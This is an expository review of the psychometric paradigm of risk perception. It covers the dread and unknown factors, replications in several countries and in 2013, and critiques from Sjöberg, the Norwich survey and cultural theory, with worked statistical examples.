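# Replications and critiques of the psychometric paradigm and its dread factor

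## How the risk map is made and what it claims

The psychometric paradigm is a method of studying perceived risk in which people rate many hazards (activities, technologies or events, such as skiing or nuclear power) on numerical scales and researchers analyse the ratings statistically. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues introduced it in Oregon in 1978. Its best-known product is the risk map, a chart that plots hazards by two factors. The dread factor combines qualities such as catastrophic potential and the likelihood of death, and the unknown factor combines qualities such as newness and delayed harm. Nuclear reactors score high on both factors and bicycles low on both.

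Researchers have since repeated the survey in Norway, Hungary, Korea and elsewhere, and critics have disputed how much of public opinion about risk the two factors capture. Much of the dispute depends on which ratings researchers include in the calculation and which they average away beforehand.

### The 1978 survey

The survey was a response to Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 had tried to answer "How safe is safe enough?" from historical data on risks and benefits. Starr assumed that society had already roughly optimised the balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so existing data would show what risks people accept. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986), he concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that the public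 will accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity than from an involuntary one with the same benefit. Fischhoff and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions and decided to ask people directly.

Their 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some members' husbands, so they were not a cross-section of the American public. The 30 hazards ranged from handguns, smoking and nuclear power to home appliances, food colouring and school football. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, later reran the survey with instructions as close to the original as possible and describe each task in detail.

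One group of respondents judged risk and another judged benefit. The risk group considered the chance of dying as a result of each activity, for everyone it affects. Electricity, for example, can kill the miners who dig coal for power stations as well as people who get a shock at home. The group put the 30 activities in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity scored 20 was judged twice as risky as the least risky one. This overall score is the riskiness rating. The benefit group followed the same steps but ignored risk and considered benefits such as jobs, money, enjoyment and contributions to health.

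Both groups then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who thought a risk too high also said how many times safer the activity would have to become. Dividing the riskiness rating by that number gives an acceptable level of risk. For example, an activity rated 50 that ought to be twice as safe has an acceptable level of 25.

Last came nine seven-point scales, one for each risk characteristic.

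| Risk characteristic | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | immediate death or injury | delayed death or injury |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | new | old |
| Catastrophic potential | kills people one at a time | kills large numbers at once |
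| Dread | people can think about it calmly | people greatly dread it |
| Severity | a mishap is certain not to be fatal | a mishap is certain to be fatal |

Respondents thought most current risks were too high. Their ratings of current risk were only weakly related to their ratings of benefit, but the risk they considered acceptable rose with benefit, which gave some support to Starr's general idea. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that the nine characteristics reduced to two dimensions, which helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Later work used the two dimensions mainly to predict the riskiness ratings themselves.

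### From ratings to a map

The answers to the nine scales form a three-dimensional block of people, hazards and scales. With 76 people, 30 hazards and nine scales, the block has 20,520 cells. The standard method averages over all the people, which leaves one table of 30 hazards by nine scales, or 270 numbers, and the rest of the analysis uses only this table. A researcher can instead take a slice for a single hazard, which gives a table of people by scales, or for a single person, which gives a table of hazards by scales.

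Averaging many people's answers limits the effect of any one careless answer, but it also discards information. A mean dread score of 4 could come from a group in which everyone answered 4, or from a group split evenly between 1 and 7.

The table below illustrates the next step with invented mean ratings for four hazards on three scales. The newness scale is reversed so that 7 means new. The last column gives the mean riskiness rating.

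| Hazard | Dread | Catastrophic potential | Newness | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 6 | 6 | 70 |
| Commercial aviation | 5 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| Motorcycles | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Food colouring | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (perfect agreement). In this table, dread and catastrophic potential have a correlation of 0.89, and newness has a correlation of 0 with both.

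Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace many columns with a few. Dread and catastrophic potential carry nearly the same information about these four hazards, so one combined score can replace both, but newness needs its own score. These new scores are called factors, and a scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. Here dread and catastrophic potential each load 0.97 on the first factor, while newness loads 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Together the two factors retain 96% of the variance (the differences among hazards) in the original three columns. Plotting each hazard by its two scores produces the map. Nuclear power falls in the corner for dreaded and new hazards, aviation in the corner for dreaded and old, food colouring in the corner for new but not dreaded, and motorcycles in the corner for old and not dreaded.

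The groups are less clear-cut in real data. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) used principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scales that accounts for the most variance, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. They then rotated the axes so that each scale loaded heavily on one factor and lightly on the other. The analysis produces only the loadings, so the researchers choose a name for each factor, such as "dread", by looking at which scales load together.

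R², or explained variance, is the share of the differences in one set of ratings that other ratings can predict, so it can show how well the map's two factors predict riskiness. At 0% the prediction is no better than guessing the overall average for every hazard, and at 100% it is perfect. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation. In the invented table, dread has a correlation of 0.8 with riskiness, so it explains 64% of the variance. The two factors together explain only 41%, because the first factor mixes dread with catastrophic potential, which correlates less strongly with riskiness, and newness adds nothing. The same two factors can therefore explain 96% of the variance in the characteristics but only 41% of the variance in riskiness, and both figures are called "explained variance".

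### The 1985 studies and the 1987 map

In 1985 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published fuller analyses of the 30 hazards, using ratings from League of Women Voters members and their spouses, college students, members of a business and professional club, and a group of risk-assessment experts. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) report in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* that two factors explained 77–84% of the variance in the averaged characteristic ratings. They also calculated from the published correlations that the factors explained about 50–61% of the variance in mean riskiness for the lay groups and about 4% for the experts.

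For 25 of the hazards, *Rating the Risks* compared riskiness ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for annual fatalities, while the lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the club members ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth.

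Two further studies from 1985 asked students to rate more hazards on more characteristics. They found a third factor, which reflects how many people are exposed to a hazard. The three factors accounted for 79–85% of the variance in the characteristics and, as calculated by Willis and colleagues, about 76–79% of the variance in mean riskiness. The rise from 50–61% is not a like-for-like improvement because the number of factors, the hazards and the scales all changed.

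Slovic's 1987 map, published in *Science*, comes from this larger body of work. It places 81 hazards by their scores on two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, derived from 18 characteristics. DNA technology and radioactive waste score high on both factors. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high only on unknown risk, nerve gas and large dams only on dread risk, and power mowers and recreational boating on neither. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople judged it on average, and the more they wanted strict regulation.

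Position on the map also predicted how much of a warning people would see in a small accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident killing one or two people would serve as a warning about each of 30 hazards. The mean answers correlated 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined (an R² of about 85%). The unknown factor therefore predicted these answers better than dread did, although dread was the better predictor of judgements of riskiness. Slovic and colleagues used these results to explain why the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did so much damage to the nuclear industry even though it caused no immediate deaths.

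### The dread rating and the dread factor

"Dread" has two meanings in this literature. One is the dread rating, which is the answer to a single question. Fox-Glassman and Weber reproduce the question, which contrasts a risk that people "can think about reasonably calmly" with one they have "great dread for—on the level of a gut reaction". The wording refers to people in general, so a respondent who doesn't fear nuclear power could still give it a 7.

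The dread factor is a weighted combination of several scales, and its make-up depends on which scales the researchers include. In the 1978 survey it consisted mainly of the dread rating, catastrophic potential and severity. On the 1987 map it also includes control, fairness, risk to future generations and whether the risk is easy to reduce, among others. Voluntariness was part of the unknown factor in 1978 and moved to the dread factor in later studies.

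The dread factor's components differ in how well they predict riskiness. Slovic and colleagues pooled the answers of 95 laypeople and calculated each component's correlation with riskiness across the 30 hazards. The correlation was 0.71 for severity (how likely a mishap is to be fatal), 0.68 for the dread rating and only 0.30 for catastrophic potential. For voluntariness, which is prominent in Starr's account of what people accept, it was −0.05. A strong result for the dread factor is therefore not evidence that a feeling of dread drives people's judgements of risk, since much of the factor's predictive power may come from the belief that a mishap would be fatal.

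### Three different claims

Later disputes often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most basic claim is that the characteristics group into two factors. The averaged data strongly support this, since the same two factors appeared in all four groups in 1985, including the experts. But respondents could only answer the questions the researchers asked. Slovic and colleagues report that when Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to compare hazards directly, without any scales, people arranged them differently, placing homicide close to war and terrorism even though its ratings on the characteristics were very different from theirs. In another study, which used open-ended questions, nobody mentioned future generations, which are part of the dread factor on the 1987 map. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map".

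A further claim is that the factors predict which hazards people judge riskier on average. They did not do so for the experts, whose mean ratings on the nine characteristics were much like everyone else's and produced the same two factors. Those factors predicted almost none of the variance in the experts' riskiness ratings. The factors predicted laypeople's ratings well, but other predictors did better. *Rating the Risks* reports that the dread and severity ratings, combined with respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one, predicted the riskiness ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly. These results don't show whether dread raises judged riskiness or the reverse. The respondents who rated riskiness did so before they reached the nine scales, and someone who has just called a hazard very risky may be readier to call it dreaded.

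The most ambitious claim is that the factors explain what an individual thinks. On this view, some people call pesticides dangerous because they see a potential for catastrophe that people who call them safe do not see. Slovic and colleagues argued that a theory valid for a group ought to hold for many of its members, but they also accepted that a pattern found across hazards need not appear among people judging the same hazard. In their own data, the average correlation between the dread rating and riskiness fell from 0.68 across hazards to 0.19 across people.

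## Repeating the survey in other countries and decades

Most of the researchers who repeated the survey also averaged the ratings across participants before analyzing them, so their results concern differences between hazards, not between people. A repeat survey can reproduce some of the original results but not others. The characteristics may form the same two factors while individual hazards change position on the map, or the hazards may keep their order while people in one country rate nearly everything as less risky.

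### Hungary, Norway and Poland

In the early 1980s, some critics argued that a society's culture alone determines what counts as a risk. If so, people in a very different society should sort hazards by different criteria. Englander, Farago and colleagues (1986) tested this in *A comparative analysis of risk perception in Hungary and the United States* by translating the American questionnaires for use in Hungary, then a communist country.

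In *Kockázatészlelés az Egyesült Államokban és Magyarországon*, Englander, Faragó and colleagues (1987) report a survey of two groups of 30 Hungarian students, carried out in 1982 and 1983. One group rated the riskiness of 90 hazards from 0 to 100, and the other rated 30 hazards on the nine characteristics from Oregon. The researchers had predicted factors clearly different from the American ones, but found an unknown factor with 45% of the variance and a dread factor with 29%. No other factor had more than 7%. The 30 hazards also had roughly similar positions in the two countries, with correlations of 0.85 on the dread factor and 0.78 on the unknown factor. The main exception was severity. In the American data, hazards likely to kill in a mishap scored high on the dread factor, but in the Hungarian data they scored low on the unknown factor, which means the Hungarians tended to see familiar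 hazards as the deadly ones.

The two groups' riskiness ratings differed much more than their factor maps did. The mean across the 90 hazards was 39.4 for the Americans and 21.1 for the Hungarians, and Americans rated 84 of the hazards higher than Hungarians did. The rankings also differed, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two countries. Americans ranked the insecticide DDT third and Hungarians ranked it 33rd, while smoking and alcohol ranked highest in Hungary. For the 34 hazards with expert estimates of deaths in the United States, Hungarian ratings correlated with estimated deaths in an average year (0.63) but hardly with deaths in the worst conceivable accident (0.17). American ratings correlated weakly with both (0.28 and 0.38).

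*Societal risks as seen by a Norwegian public* (Teigen, Brun and Slovic, 1988) found that Norwegian students rated most hazards clearly lower than Americans did and slightly higher than Hungarians did. The Norwegians worried more than either group about narcotics, and less than Americans about chemicals in food and farming. Nine characteristics again reduced to two factors, but the researchers named them "fatal risk" and "involuntary risk". Whether these match the dread and unknown factors is partly a matter of labelling. It also depends on which American study one compares, because involuntariness moved between factors across the American studies.

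In *Risk Perception in Poland*, Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic (1990) checked whether the choice of hazards had produced the factors. Their 140 respondents, who included engineers, technicians, teachers, journalists and doctors from two regions, rated 40 hazards on 15 characteristics. Thirteen of the hazards reflected Polish life at the time, such as food shortages, repression and social tension. A dread factor explained 46% of the variance and an unknown factor explained 26%. The authors found the same factors when they analysed only the 27 hazards that also appeared in the other countries' surveys. The local hazards mattered a great deal to respondents, who rated food shortages third, behind warfare and nuclear weapons and well ahead of nuclear power.

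The table compares riskiness ratings for the 27 shared hazards.

| Country | Mean riskiness (0–100) | Correlation with American ratings |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.1 | – |
| Poland | 38.1 | 0.87 |
| Norway | 32.4 | 0.80 |
| Hungary | 27.7 | 0.61 |

Goszczynska and colleagues suggest that people in larger countries hear about more accidents at home and so rate risks higher. Hungary is an exception, with more people than Norway but lower ratings, which they attribute to a press that reported few domestic accidents. They also cite a Soviet survey with a mean rating of only 16.4 across 56 hazards, and again point to censorship. The ratings cover only five countries, and either explanation can be used where the other fails, so the data cannot establish which is right. The samples also differed in age and occupation, and a score of 40 may not mean the same thing to a Polish engineer as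 to an American student.

### Chile: risk to society and risk to oneself

In *Risk Perception in a Developing Country*, Bronfman and Cifuentes (2003) surveyed 508 residents of Santiago, a far larger sample than any of the European ones. Respondents rated 54 hazards on 16 characteristics. The dread factor accounted for 37% of the variance, the unknown factor for 28%, and a third factor, which they called "personal effect", for 15%.

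The survey also separated risk to society from risk to the respondent, which most other surveys had combined. Dread was the best predictor of perceived risk to society, but it did not significantly predict perceived personal risk, for which the strongest predictor was personal effect. On average, respondents thought they had less exposure to the hazards, and more knowledge and control, than the general population.

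Respondents in Oregon were asked about the risk of dying for everyone an activity affects, and those in Poland about the risk to Polish society as a whole. The dread factor therefore predicted which hazards people think are bad for the public, and the Chilean results suggest that this success does not carry over to what people fear for themselves. Bronfman and Cifuentes also found that averaging people's answers exaggerates the correlations, though individual answers tended in the same direction.

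### The Oregon survey again in 2013

The surveys abroad often used different questions, but Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the original hazards and characteristics. In August 2013 they recruited 83 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risk and 42 judged benefit. They were more varied than the League members of 1978 and agreed with one another less.

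The order of the hazards in 2013 was close to that of 1978, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Respondents in 2013 rated handguns, nuclear power and smoking among the riskiest, and food colouring and preservatives among the least risky. Two factors again accounted for most of the variance in the hazards' characteristics (84%, against 80% in 1978), and together they explained 60% of the variance in mean riskiness.

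However, the unknown factor's share of the variance fell from 59% in 1978 to 47% in 2013, while the dread factor's share rose from 21% to 37%. The dread rating loaded on both factors in 1978 (0.67 on unknown and 0.60 on dread) but almost entirely on the dread factor in 2013 (−0.20 on unknown and 0.90 on dread). Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that growing knowledge may have weakened the unknown factor and that 24-hour news may have strengthened dread.

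Much of the change has a simpler explanation. The published loadings in both studies are unrotated, so the first axis points in whatever direction the ratings vary most. A modest change in the ratings can turn both axes without moving the hazards far relative to one another. If the 1978 axes are turned by 35 degrees, the dread rating's loading on the dread factor becomes 0.60 × cos 35° + 0.67 × sin 35°, or 0.88, which is close to the 2013 figure. The "turned" columns below show the results of the same calculation for the other characteristics.

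| Characteristic (high end of scale) | Unknown 1978 | Unknown 1978, turned | Unknown 2013 | Dread 1978 | Dread 1978, turned | Dread 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.45 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | −0.39 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.28 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
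| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.54 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | −0.79 | −0.88 | 0.14 | −0.38 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.18 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | −0.43 | −0.70 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| **Share of variance** | 59% | 45% | 47% | 21% | 34% | 37% |

After the rotation, the 1978 factors split the variance in almost the same proportions as the 2013 factors, so the apparent rise of dread comes mostly from how the axes were oriented. A smaller change remains, with the dreaded and catastrophic hazards leaning slightly towards the unknown in 1978 and slightly towards the known in 2013. Nuclear power probably contributed, since it fell from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 hazards. Vaccinations and school football rose on both factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat all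 these shifts as rough estimates because both samples were small and a difference between League members and online workers could be mistaken for a difference between decades.

Some of the 1978 findings did not recur in 2013. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the safer people wanted it to become, with correlations of 0.66 in the risk group and 0.75 in the benefit group. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. The modest link between an activity's benefit and its acceptable risk, which had given Starr some support, also disappeared.

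Both failures rest on the same set of answers, some of which are hard to believe. According to the published averages, the risk group wanted skiing and police work to become about 12 times safer but was content with the risks of smoking and handguns as they were. The benefit group's averages are similarly odd. Respondents may have held these views, but a mix-up in matching answers to activities would produce the same pattern. Until someone checks the raw data, these answers are weak evidence that people have stopped wanting the biggest risks reduced. Respondents also called the present risk acceptable in 66% of their judgements, up from 40%, and a mix-up would not affect that change.

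At a given level of dread, respondents also rated better-known hazards, those with lower unknown scores, as riskier. The relationship between unknown scores and risk to society was also negative in Chile, and this pattern fits the Hungarian view that familiar hazards are the deadly ones. It counts against the common reading of the map, in which people fear whatever is new and poorly understood. However, the pattern may reflect the list of hazards more than psychology, since smoking, handguns and motor vehicles are both familiar and deadly.

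The 2013 data also can't show which individual characteristics matter. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine characteristics to predict riskiness, neither dread nor severity contributed significantly, although both had correlated strongly with riskiness in 1978. Newness and lack of knowledge among those exposed correlated at 0.86, but one raised the predicted riskiness and the other lowered it. An analysis of only 30 hazards can barely separate the effects of characteristics that overlap so closely.

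### New hazards and new questions

Control and voluntariness moved between factors in the American surveys, and they do so again in recent work on disease. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers the American public's views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences fell on one factor, and lack of knowledge among scientists and among the public fell on another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor in two of the four. These results do not directly test the map, because an analysis of a single disease or vaccine has to compare people rather than hazards. But the characteristics that consistently grouped together are the ones at the core of each factor in the averaged surveys.

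New questions can produce new factors as well. In a survey of 24 societal risks, researchers added scales on whether a risk involves something morally reprehensible and whether scientists and the public dispute it. In both a household sample of 418 people and a sample of 88 students, dispute formed its own factor in addition to the unknown factor, while morality merged with dread. Morality and dread still contributed separately to predicting riskiness, and dispute and the unknown factor added little. The original questionnaire had no question about morality, so some of the predictive power that earlier researchers attributed to dread may come from moral disapproval.

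### What the dread factor measures

Three characteristics most reliably make up the dread factor. Two of them, catastrophic potential and severity, describe consequences, and only the third, the dread rating, refers to a feeling. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that researchers have not measured dread appropriately and that it explains little of perceived risk. This criticism has some basis in the wording of the question, because the calm end of the scale describes a risk that people "have learned to live with", so respondents have to judge familiarity and emotion in a single answer.

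Averaged ratings cannot easily separate the feeling of dread from the severity of the consequences. In the 2013 data, the two had a correlation of 0.75 across hazards. Health researchers often measure them separately. Protection motivation theory, which concerns how people respond to health threats, treats a threat's perceived severity as distinct from fear of it, according to *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*.

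In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tried to separate emotion from judgments of severity by experiment. Across three phases, 1,838 respondents from 28 countries completed either an emotionally or a neutrally worded questionnaire based on the dread factor. Emotion mainly affected answers about personal control and voluntary choice, and did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mainly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor related to control and choice.

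The experiment is good evidence that emotive wording does not inflate estimates of severity. It is weaker evidence that feelings do not affect those estimates, since people who already dread a nuclear accident may feel that dread however the question is worded. Even so, a government that took a high dread score as a sign of panic might try to calm people who were actually worried about how many would die.

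### What repetition can establish

The two factors are unlikely to be peculiar to American culture or to the original list of 30 activities. The Hungarian researchers predicted different factors and did not find them, and the Polish researchers changed a third of the hazards with little effect. Sjöberg therefore goes too far in arguing that frequent replication is irrelevant to the paradigm's validity, on the grounds that nearly all the studies used the same misleading method.

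Repeating the survey cannot rule out a cause that all the surveys share. They used many of the same scales and averaged the answers in the same way, and Slovic co-authored the Hungarian, Norwegian and Polish studies. Some of the scales also overlap in meaning. An event that kills many people at once will tend to score high on severity in any country, whatever its people fear. Goszczynska and colleagues warn that rating hazards on set scales may impose the structure they found. It does not impose every detail, since severity moved to a different factor in Hungary.

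A French survey without such scales produced a very different grouping. Bouyer, Bagdassarian and colleagues (2001), in *Personality Correlates of Risk Perception*, asked 363 people only how risky each hazard was, and grouped hazards that the same people tended to rate high or low. They found ten groups, including pollutants, weapons and medical care. Nuclear power plants were grouped with railways and dams, and nuclear waste with pesticides, whereas the 1987 map puts nuclear reactors and radioactive waste in the same corner. The French study analyzed differences between people, so it does not refute a map built from averages, but another averaged survey with the same scales, however large, could not have found those groups.

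## Why people disagree about the same hazard: Sjöberg's critique and the test against cultural theory

Researchers study why people disagree about a hazard, such as nuclear power, by testing whether those who see it as more dreaded or more catastrophic also rate it as riskier. They analyse each hazard separately and use individual ratings, because averaging removes the differences between people. R² measures how much of the variation in risk ratings for that hazard these characteristics predict.

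### Sjöberg's argument

Lennart Sjöberg, of the Stockholm School of Economics, used such analyses to attack the whole paradigm. He noted that the published models explain 60% or more of the variance in mean ratings. Averaging cancels out errors and individual differences, so a simple model fits means more easily than individual answers. The same characteristics explain only about 20% of the variance in individual answers. Sjöberg (1996), in *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, concluded that the model's apparent power was a "statistical illusion".

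His evidence came from 36 hazards, each analysed separately with nine psychometric scales. According to Willis and colleagues, the mean adjusted R² was 22% and the highest was 43%. (The adjustment corrects for the small rise in R² that any extra predictor brings by chance.)

Slovic and his co-authors had reported a similar drop ten years earlier, in their 1986 reanalysis of the Oregon data. The correlation between dread and riskiness was 0.68 across hazards, which corresponds to an R² of 46%, but it averaged only 0.19 across people, which corresponds to less than 4%.

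Other researchers found low but varied figures. Gardner and Gould asked people in two American states about six hazards and used four characteristics to predict riskiness. Harding and Eiser studied 15 health issues with as many as 18 predictors. In Germany, Schütz and colleagues asked 408 people about 30 consumer products and technologies, and predicted the risk people saw to themselves. In the German averages, personal risk and seriousness of injury had a correlation of 0.93, but among individuals the link varied markedly from hazard to hazard.

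| Study | Hazards | Mean R² | Range across hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and Gould | 6 | 29% | 14–46% |
| Sjöberg | 36 | 22% | up to 43% |
| Schütz and colleagues | 30 | – | 21–57% |
| Harding and Eiser | 15 | 45% | 29–64% |

Sjöberg's figure of 20% is therefore near the low end. For a few single hazards, R² approached or passed the 60% obtained from means, but no reported average across hazards was higher than 45%. His conclusion is only partly right. His argument defeats the claim that the factors explain what an individual thinks. But if the aim is to predict which hazards a population considers riskier, the means are what needs explaining, and a good fit to them is a real result. The argument also leaves open how much of the drop in R² comes from giving up averages, since Sjöberg also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people.

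### The unnatural-risk factor

Sjöberg also argued that the original questionnaire had left out an important belief, that a technology tampers with nature. In 2000 he reported two studies, one on nuclear waste and one on an accident like Chernobyl. People's ratings formed the three factors from the 1985 studies and a fourth, which he called unnatural and immoral risk. The four factors explained 66% of the variance in the characteristics for nuclear waste and 61% for the accident, but only 28% and 20% of the variance in rated riskiness.

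The new factor, tampering with nature, seems to overlap with dread more than it adds to it. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, reports that in some data sets tampering with nature accounts for dread's predictive power. This fits the survey of 24 societal risks in which moral disapproval merged with dread.

### The Norwich survey

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, asked the same people the psychometric questions and a set of questions about social outlook. Interviewers called at 423 homes in four parts of Norwich, in eastern England, and offered £5 for an interview that took nearly an hour. People in 30% of the homes took part, giving 131 usable interviews. The sample leaned towards the higher social classes.

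Respondents rated 13 hazards on nine characteristics and on five definitions of risk: overall riskiness, deaths, injuries, harm to things other than people, and unacceptability. The ratings depended heavily on the definition. Nuclear power ranked first for riskiness but eighth for deaths, and across the 13 hazards mean riskiness correlated 0.69 with unacceptability but only 0.33 with deaths.

The averaged ratings did not reproduce the dread factor. One factor covered delayed, catastrophic and long-lasting consequences, another covered involuntary and unfair exposure, and a third consisted mainly of how little the people exposed know about the risk. Dread correlated with all three (0.53, 0.60 and −0.60). Thirteen hazards are very few for a factor analysis of nine characteristics, so this is weak evidence against the usual factor structure.

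Across hazards, mean ratings of unfairness and unacceptability had a correlation of 0.78, but among individuals the correlation was significant for only four of the 13 hazards. Lack of knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of −0.91 with injuries across hazards, but within single hazards the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.10.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each cell gives a person's dread rating, followed by the same person's riskiness rating.

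| | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Person 2 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Person 3 | 7, 5 | 5, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Mean** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

In the bottom row, mean dread and mean riskiness rise together perfectly. Within each column, the people who give higher dread ratings give lower riskiness ratings. Anyone who concluded from the means that people who dread hazard A more also think it riskier would have the relationship backwards. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data in this way is called the ecological fallacy. Sjöberg uses the term for the inflated fit of averaged data, but the fallacy is the inference about individuals, which can be wrong even when the averages are accurate. Marris and colleagues suspect that early interpreters of the psychometric studies made this mistake.

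Focus groups suggested why the knowledge question produced such inconsistent results. Some participants said that people do not worry about what they don't know. Participants also said that ignorance took away their control and that governments and companies were hiding the facts. All three ideas came up in every group, so the same answer on the scale could reflect opposite feelings about the risk.

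Three characteristics did predict individual disagreement fairly consistently: dread, severity and harm to future generations. The correlation between dread and riskiness averaged 0.38 across the 13 hazards, twice the figure in the Oregon data, and ranged from 0.14 for war to 0.51 for microwave ovens.

### Cultural theory and its four biases

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and others developed cultural theory to explain the disagreement that the early psychometric studies hid by averaging people's ratings. In this theory, people fear whatever endangers their preferred way of organising society. Two dimensions, "group" and "grid", define four outlooks, or cultural biases. Group is how strongly a person belongs to bounded groups, and grid is how far fixed rules and roles restrict a person's choices.

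| Cultural bias | Group | Grid | A typical belief | Expected worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | strong | strong | young people need more discipline | crime and disorder |
| Egalitarian | strong | weak | the successful should pay more tax | nuclear power, environmental damage |
| Individualist | weak | weak | abler people should earn more | limits on free exchange |
| Fatalist | weak | strong | cooperation rarely works | no clear prediction |

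Karl Dake turned the biases into a questionnaire of statements that people agree or disagree with. Marris and colleagues used 46 statements, partly from Dake's questionnaire, and kept the 28 that clustered best into the four biases. They scored each respondent on all four. Even after this selection, the hierarchist and individualist scores correlated at 0.53, so the survey could not separate those two biases well.

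The table shows the percentage of the disagreement about each hazard that each set of predictors explained (R²). The last row gives the average across the 13 hazards.

| Hazard | Riskiness, from nine characteristics | Riskiness, from four biases | Riskiness, from sex, age, class, education and income | Unacceptability, from nine characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food colourings | 41 | 12 | 4 | 29 |
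| Nuclear power | 34 | 2 | 4 | 42 |
| Genetic engineering | 32 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Mugging | 31 | 5 | 16 | 35 |
| Microwave ovens | 27 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Car driving | 26 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Sunbathing | 25 | 5 | 5 | 34 |
| Terrorism | 22 | 2 | 6 | 23 |
| Ozone depletion | 21 | 9 | 3 | 50 |
| Home accidents | 17 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| AIDS | 15 | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 14 | 0 | 8 | 25 |
| War | 6 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
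| **Mean** | 24 | 3 | 6 | 30 |

Marris and colleagues report that the risk characteristics explained up to 50% of the variance in people's judgements, while cultural biases explained at most 14%. The 50% is for the unacceptability of ozone depletion. For riskiness, the characteristics explained at most 41% and an average of 24%, compared with 12% and 3% for the biases.

Respondents disagreed widely about how risky war is, but nearly all rated it high on catastrophic potential (mean 4.8 out of 5) and severity (4.6). Ratings that barely vary can't explain the disagreement, even if everyone has those qualities in mind when judging the risk. A low R² for a single hazard therefore doesn't show that a characteristic is unimportant to people's judgement of it.

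### Weak correlations in the predicted pattern

Marris and colleagues predicted 25 links between people's outlooks and high or low concern about particular hazards, and they found 18 of them. As predicted, egalitarians worried more about nuclear power and ozone depletion, hierarchists worried more about mugging and terrorism, and individualists worried less about environmental threats. Of the other seven links, three did not appear and four ran in the opposite direction.

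The scoring was generous, because a prediction counted as confirmed if it held for any of the five definitions of risk. But if each test had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, five independent tests would confirm about 23% of false predictions, or roughly six of the 25, far fewer than the 18 that were confirmed. The predictions are not independent, however. Egalitarians found most of the 13 hazards less acceptable, including sunbathing and alcohol, so some successes may reflect a general objection to risk rather than the selective fears that cultural theory describes.

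Cultural theory predicted that individualists would fear war because it disrupts trade, but they rated it lower than other people did. The researchers suggest that respondents were thinking of the war in the Balkans, which was then on the evening news and hardly affected business in Britain. This may be true, but if a wrong prediction can be explained so easily, the study was not a severe test of the theory.

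The results for car driving show more clearly what cultural theory can add. Egalitarian scores barely correlated with ratings of how risky driving is (0.02), but correlated at 0.33 with ratings of its harm to things other than people. The focus groups confirmed that egalitarians had exhaust fumes and road building in mind, while individualists thought of crashes. People can therefore disagree about a hazard partly because they are judging different harms under the same name.

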